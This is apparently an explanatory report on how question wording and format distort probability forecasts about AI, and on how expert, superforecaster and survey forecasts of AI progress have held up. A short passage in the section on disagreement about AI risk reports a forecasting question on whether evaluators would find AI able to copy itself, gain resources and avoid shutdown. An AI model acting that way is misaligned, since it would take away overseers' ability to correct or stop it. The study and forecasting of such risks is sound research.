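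Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found signs of partition dependence in all four sets of prediction market prices they examined. In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 35 cents for a claim that pays a dollar can be read as a probability of 35%. Economists might expect trading to remove this bias, because traders can profit from other people's mistakes.

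In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded claims on share prices, sports results and the weather. The researchers divided each range of outcomes into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, gives the prices for the temperature in Münster, Germany. Claims on 20 to 23.9°C traded at 0.354 and claims on 24°C or more at 0.496, a total of 0.85. The group that saw these as one interval priced it at 0.707. On average, the sum of the separate prices exceeded the merged price by 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance.

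The bias also persisted in an experiment that ran for several weeks instead of two hours, in which 456 people bet on the basketball playoffs and the football World Cup. For example, one group bet on whether the Miami Heat would win 4 to 7 games or 8 to 11, while another bet on the combined range of 4 to 11. People's probabilities for the separate ranges typically added up to 0.20 more than their probability for the combined range in basketball, and 0.15 more in football.

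The other two sets of prices came from real markets, where the researchers couldn't change the options. Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs had run 153 markets on economic statistics, and their prices forecast the statistics fairly well but leaned towards equal probabilities. In records of 6.3 million racehorse starts, bettors overrated outsiders more when fewer horses were running, as they would if they leaned towards giving each horse an equal chance. Something else could explain either result, but Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no single alternative explains all four results.

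### Estimating the belief behind an answer

If people mix their beliefs with equal shares, two versions of a question can reveal how much of each went into the answer. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind to reduce partition dependence. In a simple version, w is the weight that people give to equal shares:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × equal share

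In the temperature market, both groups of traders saw three options. For the first group, two of the options were at or above 20°C, so splitting the probability equally among the three would give "20°C or more" a probability of 2/3. For the second group, only one option was in that range, so an equal split would give 1/3.

| | Two separate intervals | One merged interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for 20°C or more | 0.667 | 0.333 |
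| Price for 20°C or more | 0.850 | 0.707 |

If both groups had the same belief and the same w, then w is the difference in prices (0.143) divided by the difference in equal shares (0.333), or about 43%. In the merged market, equal shares would then have contributed 0.43 × 0.333, or 0.143, to the price of 0.707. The remaining 0.564 would be 57% of the traders' belief, which puts that belief at about 99%.

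Averaging the two prices would have given 78%. Under this model, that estimate is too low, because both equal shares were below the probability the traders believed, so each format pulled its price down.

The corrected figure is sensitive to small changes in the prices, however. If the merged claim had traded at 0.75, w would have been 30% and the belief 93%. The average gap for finance implies a w of 80%, so only a fifth of the price would reflect what the traders believed, and a small error in the prices could change the corrected figure a lot. A researcher would need many questions to estimate w well.

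### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of question format on AI forecasts came from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, the median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

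The answers in the first pair differ by a factor of 750,000, and those in the second by a factor of 600,000. At most one answer in each pair can be close to what these people would say after careful thought.

The survey changed two things at once, so it can't separate the effect of writing odds from the effect of seeing examples. The format alone might matter, because people mostly see percentages in places like election forecasts, where the numbers are rarely tiny, and see odds in lotteries. The examples might matter too, since 1 in 15 million is close to the chance of becoming president. An experiment could separate these explanations by having four groups answer in either percentages or odds, with or without examples. It could also show some people examples of more common events, such as rolling a five with a die, to see whether the answers rise again.

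The tendency to divide probability equally among the options could explain part of the gap. Someone who considers extinction practically impossible, but gives only 10% weight to an even split between yes and no, will answer 5%, the kind of number that appears in headlines.

One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller for the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had considered views about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the odds format cut the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction by a factor of only 1,000, the estimate would become about 1 in 260,000.

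### The AI Impacts survey

The research group AI Impacts has tested the effects of question wording in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those the group contacted in October 2023. The group randomly assigned which version of a question each person saw.

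For questions about when AI would reach a milestone, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen by given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The survey also used two definitions of human-level AI. One requires that machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people can, and the other requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

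| Question | Time until a 50% chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents supply the years | 17 years |
| All tasks, respondents supply the probabilities | 34 years |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 years (2047) |
| All occupations, both versions combined | 93 years (2116) |

Asking respondents for probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast wait. The definition of the milestone made an even bigger difference. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every job more than sixty years after they could beat people at every task, although a machine that beats people at every task would seem able to do every job made up of those tasks. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

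Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference between the answers. The question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the question about all occupations did not. Before answering the question about all occupations, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and also thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Some respondents may also believe an occupation involves more than a set of tasks. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the date when researchers expect human-level AI is relying on one of two definitions that look nearly equivalent.

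For the outcome question, respondents had to assume that human-level AI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction). An even split would put 20% on each result, and so 40% on the two bad ones combined. The median answer was 10% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad, and the average for extremely bad was 9%. A separate 2019 survey of AI researchers used the same five categories, and its medians, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%.

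Equal shares could have influenced researchers' answers, even though they clearly didn't just divide the total by five. In the simple model, a stated 5% reflects a belief of 3.3% if w is 10%, and 1.25% if w is 20%. For that answer, w can't be above 25%, because equal shares alone would then contribute more than 5 percentage points. The traders' 43% is therefore far too high for the median researcher, but even a small w would matter for such a low probability.

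The survey's other questions give a rough check on this. Each respondent also answered one of three direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", where an equal split between yes and no would be 50% instead of 20%. With a w of 20%, that change alone would add six percentage points. Two of the three versions had a median of 5%, the same as the five-category question, which suggests that the pull toward an equal split is weak. The share of people who gave at least 10% was a little higher on the direct questions, at 41% to 51% compared with 38%. The model predicts a difference in that direction, but the events are not quite the same, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

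The third version, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, had a median of 10%. A version about the same outcomes from AI advances of any kind had a median of 5%. The probability for the third version should be lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause those outcomes. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

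AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who write 5% really mean something like one in a million. Someone with such a tiny probability in mind who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave more than 10%, and those answers are hard to explain as failed attempts to write a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's, but if the percentages were a beginner's mistake, further thought should have lowered them. These are good reasons to think that most respondents meant a probability of several per cent, though they don't show that the probability is accurate. AI Impacts says that the forecasts are inconsistent across wordings and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

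AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

### Three scenarios and a vote

A dispute in late 2025 concerned both the options in a question put to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and the meaning of the answers. The panel read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and some homes have robots that can load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario falls between them. The panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

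The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The institute first announced these figures as probabilities, so experts appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance.

A critic on an online forum objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that respondents could not choose "none of these". One of the report's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. The author added that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, that other questions covered a wider range, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed that the published results needed the words "best matching".

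That reply resolves the complaint about logic, since every possible future has a best match, but partition dependence would still affect the answers. If panellists gave equal shares the same 43% weight as the temperature traders did, adding a fourth scenario below "slow" would raise the equal share for "slow or slower" from 1/3 to 1/2, and the average answer from 28% to about 35%. AI experts probably give equal shares less weight, but nobody can tell how much less from a question asked in only one format.

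The critic's other, more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Another forecaster might be certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that the panel will split 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid. They would answer 20% for rapid even though they see no chance that most of the panel will pick it.

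The two quantities agree only in special cases. If a forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous in every scenario, the average share they expect for "rapid" equals their probability of rapid progress. Even then, the question is unclear about whether to report the average share or the most likely one. For example, a forecaster might see a 51% chance of a transformation so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and a 49% chance of almost no progress. They could reasonably answer 51% (the average share) or 100% (the most likely share).

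The author defended the format, saying it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, and at first maintained that the results could be expressed as probabilities. After the commenter titotal also made the criticism, the institute changed the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute's later question about AGI doesn't have this problem because it asks for a probability, the chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

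### What a second format can correct

Partition dependence is the easiest of these biases to correct, because there is a model of how the options change the answer. In this model, an answer is a weighted average of the respondent's belief and an equal share for each option, with weight w on the equal share. Suppose a survey asks half of an expert panel whether advanced AI will turn out well or badly, and splits "badly" into extinction, AI control and dictatorship for the other half. The first half gives a bad outcome 20%, and the second half gives the three bad outcomes 25% in total. The equal share for a bad outcome rises from 50% to 75% between the two versions, while the answer rises by only 5 points, so w is 5/25, or 20%. The belief that fits both answers is 12.5%.

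No such model exists for percentages and odds, so asking in a second format can reveal that bias but not remove it. Averaging 5% and 1 in 15 million doesn't help, since the arithmetic mean is 2.5% and the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000. Researchers could test both formats on rare events with known frequencies to see which gives better estimates.

The effect of wording is easier to study in questions about when AI milestones will arrive, because some of the answers become known. Researchers could ask both versions about milestones expected within a few years and find out whether forecasts are better when the question supplies years or when it supplies probabilities. Repeating the same wording also helps to measure changes in opinion, since a constant bias largely cancels out. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AI doing all tasks moved 13 years earlier,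 and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The surveyed researchers had clearly come to expect human-level AI sooner, though how much sooner depended on the question.

No correction can recover probabilities from the predicted votes, because forecasters with very different beliefs can predict the same vote share. The institute would have to ask the panellists for their probabilities directly.

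## What experts and forecasters predicted, and how resolved forecasts turned out

We can now start checking the AI forecasts of three groups: the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, 421 people who forecast 2025 in an online survey, and a panel of experts surveyed regularly since June 2025. Nearly all of the AI questions with known answers are arrival questions, and on those the three groups underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it. Few of their outcome forecasts can be checked yet, so whether skill at arrival questions carries over to outcome questions is still a matter of judgment.

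### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

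| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) was about twice the superforecasters', and their median probability of extinction was six times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that experts saw a 30% chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone, while superforecasters saw about an 11% chance, though these ratios are only a rough guide to what any individual believes. People who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

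Karger and colleagues think the two groups may have failed to persuade each other because participants were looking for support for their existing views. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the recipient had forgotten the details.

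The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction may be more willing to spend months discussing it, which would raise the experts' median even if they knew no more than those who left or never joined.

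### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI results. For those four, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

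| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

A single miss, such as the olympiad result, can be strong evidence about whose forecasts to trust. If a rival forecaster had given that result a 25% chance, against the 2.3% forecast, the likelihood ratio would be 25 divided by 2.3, or about 11 to 1 in the rival's favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour the rival with 92% confidence. The experts actually gave the result 8.6%, so the same calculation gives 79% confidence in them.

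However, singling out the olympiad question because it was a surprise exaggerates the evidence. If a calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 38 independent events, there is a 59% chance that at least one will happen, so a critic who searches the whole list for the worst miss will usually find one. The other three AI questions therefore matter, because the superforecasters gave all three low probabilities.

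Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this is valid only if the questions are independent, and all four depended on how fast AI improved. As a simple model of this dependence, suppose each of the four results has an 80% chance if AI progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow, and the two groups disagree only about how likely fast progress is.

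| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Any one of the results | 9.8% | 25.4% | 2.6 |
| All four results | 4.1% | 12.3% | 3.0 |

The middle row is close to the real averages. If the questions were independent, four results would favour the experts by 2.6 to the fourth power, or about 45 to 1. In this model they favour the experts by only 3 to 1, barely more than the 2.6 to 1 from a single result, because the first surprise reveals almost everything about the speed of progress and the next three add little.

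Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Forecasts of green technology help explain why the experts had no overall lead, because both groups expected too much progress. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

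In both cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them look more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts' lead on AI could therefore come from knowing more about AI, or from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress that happened to be right for AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation of participants' accuracy. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. A sample of educated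 members of the public did far worse, at about the third percentile of participants.

### A survey about 2025

The next test covered a single year and drew on people who expected AI to advance fast. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people for its 2025 survey, mainly through social media and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

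| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
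| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 percentage points. However, OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and about two-thirds of the people on the final leaderboard answered after that. This made the FrontierMath result easier for them to predict, because they had to foresee a one-year rise to 40% from 24% rather than from 2%.

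A median forecast should be too low about half the time, but here it was too low on five of the seven questions. A fair coin gives at least five heads in seven tosses 23% of the time, so the count alone is no evidence of bias, particularly as the questions are related. The size of the revenue error is stronger evidence. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, and even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

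The forecasters expected AI to transform the world within about fifteen years, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Epoch AI suggests that they had better data to extrapolate for benchmarks than for effects on society.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of its models' risk in three areas. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to conclude much from.

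In the AI Futures Project's survey, people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that accurate benchmark forecasts from people with a median date of 2030 would naively suggest that the world is on track for 2030, but the similar accuracy of the two groups undercuts that inference. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much the benchmarks matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. An accurate forecast of scores does little to settle their dispute. The 2026 edition of the survey closed on 25 January and covers the whole year, so full results aren't due until 2027.

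### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel partly because public arguments about AI rarely produce checkable forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

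The experts on this panel disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the total variation in the forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the rest to differences between experts. A reader who consulted one randomly chosen panellist would therefore get a misleadingly narrow range.

To measure AI's overall effect, the panel uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. It ranks technologies by their importance to society, like the Richter scale for earthquakes. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected these average probabilities for where AI will stand in 2040:

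| Level | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or below: technology of the decade (such as credit cards) or less | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century (such as electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium (such as agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch (comparable to the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among people who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, roughly halving the gap between the groups. Most individuals changed little, but 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

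Revisions like these can reveal poor calibration before a question resolves. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so a calibrated forecaster's revisions shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. One rise in nine months is too little to show a drift, but the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had also moved their dates for human-level AI earlier. A third or fourth revision in the same direction would suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly.

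Some of the panel's near-term forecasts have already proved clearly wrong. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous leading models had solved one each, or three different problems between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the scores imply, although the score predicted for 2030 was still reached about five years early.

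The spring 2026 survey asked about the length of software tasks that AI can do, measured by how long a human expert would need. The evaluation group METR estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had risen in 18 days by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

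The experts' longer forecast on this measure is hard to reconcile with their shorter one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks in autumn 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is much closer to the trend. An expert could defend 2030 by arguing that progress will slow, but in the tournament, extending the trend beat most individuals' judgement.

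Superforecasters looked like the sceptics in 2022, but by 2026 their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' 2050. Individual experts were very uncertain about the date, giving a median probability of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

### Two prize problems in eleven weeks

In 2025 the panel also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes of $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of doing so by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

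On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved one of them. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains that the proof shows the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and make a fluid's speed infinite. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

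The panel's question hasn't formally resolved because the Clay Institute must first recognise the solution. Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute waits for publication in a qualifying outlet, then at least two more years, and for general acceptance among mathematicians. The last time it awarded a prize, seven years passed between publication and the award. The Clay Institute's president says its prize rules date from "a pre-AI era", and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge will receive the money.

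If the answer is eventually yes, the 60% forecast won't have failed, because yes is the more likely outcome at 60%. The median forecast would earn a good Brier score of 0.16. Calibration depends on how many of a forecaster's 60% claims come true by their deadlines, no matter how early. If a run of events forecast at 60% all happened, 60% would have been too low.

For the earlier deadline of 2030, the panel's median forecast was only about 20%. If the Clay Institute acts by then, that forecast will get a poor Brier score of 0.63, compared with 0.16 for the forecast of the same event over the longer period. Spread evenly, the 20% implies a chance of about 4% a year, or 7% if panellists allowed for the two-year wait, so a first solution within about a year was a surprise. Mayland had given 40% by 2030, which implies roughly twice the yearly chance, so the early solution favours his view over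 the median by about 2 to 1.

Mayland's main reason was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The panel's median forecasts of AI progress were generally far slower than company leaders'. Hassabis was right about the timing, although a rival company solved one first. One correct forecast doesn't show that executives' forecasts are reliable, since they make many bold predictions and people remember the ones that come true.

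Other forecasters' errors are harder to excuse, because they could see the summer's results in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but it had only 17 forecasters and a stricter standard, since it requires the AI to work alone and a paper to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain open until 2035.

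How much these proofs should change a forecast of AGI depends on the forecaster's other beliefs. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Understanding AI also considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. A forecaster who had expected mathematics and most office work to both take AI decades, for the same reasons, has reason to bring the AGI date forward a lot, unlike one who always expected AI to master mathematics long before most office work.

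### Whether short-range skill carries over

The Cosmos Institute argues that calibration on short-range questions, where forecasters have similar past events to draw on and a chance to correct mistakes, is no guide to an unprecedented event such as extinction. One reply is that forecasting skill fades gradually as the horizon lengthens. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. But when the tournament began, the year 2100 was about 95 times as far away as 300 days, and nobody has measured forecasting skill at that distance.

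Good forecasters may also have habits that help with any question, and Mayland's account offers some support for this. He read the Clay Institute's rules, found the two-year wait and cut his probability for 2027 almost to zero. He also imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and asked why. And he had to judge whether to believe an expert outside his own field, as readers of AI risk arguments must. Although reading rules closely won't help much with forecasting human extinction, judging experts might. However, Mayland learned whom to believe from cases where the truth came out, so that skill may not carry over.

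Researchers can measure how forecasting skill varies with the type of question, at least for AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment at the Forecasting Research Institute that uses the strategy game *Freeciv*. The researchers can replay a game many times from the same point, change one thing, and see the range of results. This would show whether a system that predicts ordinary events well can also predict the effect of a decision. The method only works for questions about games that can be replayed.

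Nobody knows yet which of the tournament's long-range beliefs were right, so the near-zero correlation between those beliefs and short-range accuracy doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. The correlation might be near zero even if skill does carry over, because the participants who worried most and least about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. When two people give an event the same probability, they are equally accurate whatever happens.

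A commenter on the tournament's announcement offered weak evidence in the other direction. Some forecasters with outstanding records in public contests, such as the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that many of these forecasters belong to the same community and may have influenced one another.

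*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for short-range questions that would separate people concerned about AI from sceptics. It brought together 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read and argued over eight weeks, for a median of 80 hours among the sceptics and 31 among the concerned. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 went from 25% to 20% among the concerned and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

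The participants then searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but that it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

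The sceptics and the concerned disagreed little about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which are the usual subjects of arrival forecasts. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned gave a 40% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. So a large part of the dispute is about how quickly danger follows once AI can do most mental work, which forecasts of benchmark scores don't measure.

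The Cosmos Institute is therefore mostly right about the current evidence, but its claim that we can learn nothing from a record is too strong. Outcome forecasts depend partly on the speed of AI progress, and resolved questions provide some evidence about speed. Suppose a reader accepts the expert panel's estimates that the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, and for simplicity ignores anything in between. If the events of 2026 raise the reader's probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, the probability of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. Evidence about speed alone cannot raise it above 10%. Justifying a higher estimate, or arguing that 10% is too high, requires evidence about what advanced AI does after it arrives.

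A few open questions could supply some of that evidence. In the panel's spring 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. Several events of this size would let people compare forecasts of harm with actual harm for the first time.

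More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Even a yes would only be evidence about predicting AGI's arrival, and would not show that the experts can also predict what it will do.

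## Prediction market prices as probabilities

A prediction market price is usually a reasonable probability for an event due within days, and a worse one for an event years away. Most questions about when advanced AI will arrive have these longer horizons. Market prices are even less useful for questions about the outcomes of AI. For example, the price of a contract on human extinction would carry almost no information about the risk.

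### How an event contract works

An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, are the two largest places to trade them. Buying "no" at 70 cents is the same bet as selling "yes" at 30 cents.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a company releases a new AI model this month costs 30 cents. A trader who thinks the probability is 50% expects to gain 20 cents per contract and will buy, which pushes the price up. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, explain that in an efficient market, nobody could improve on the price as a forecast by adding polls or other available information. This doesn't require every trader to be rational, only those whose trades set the price.

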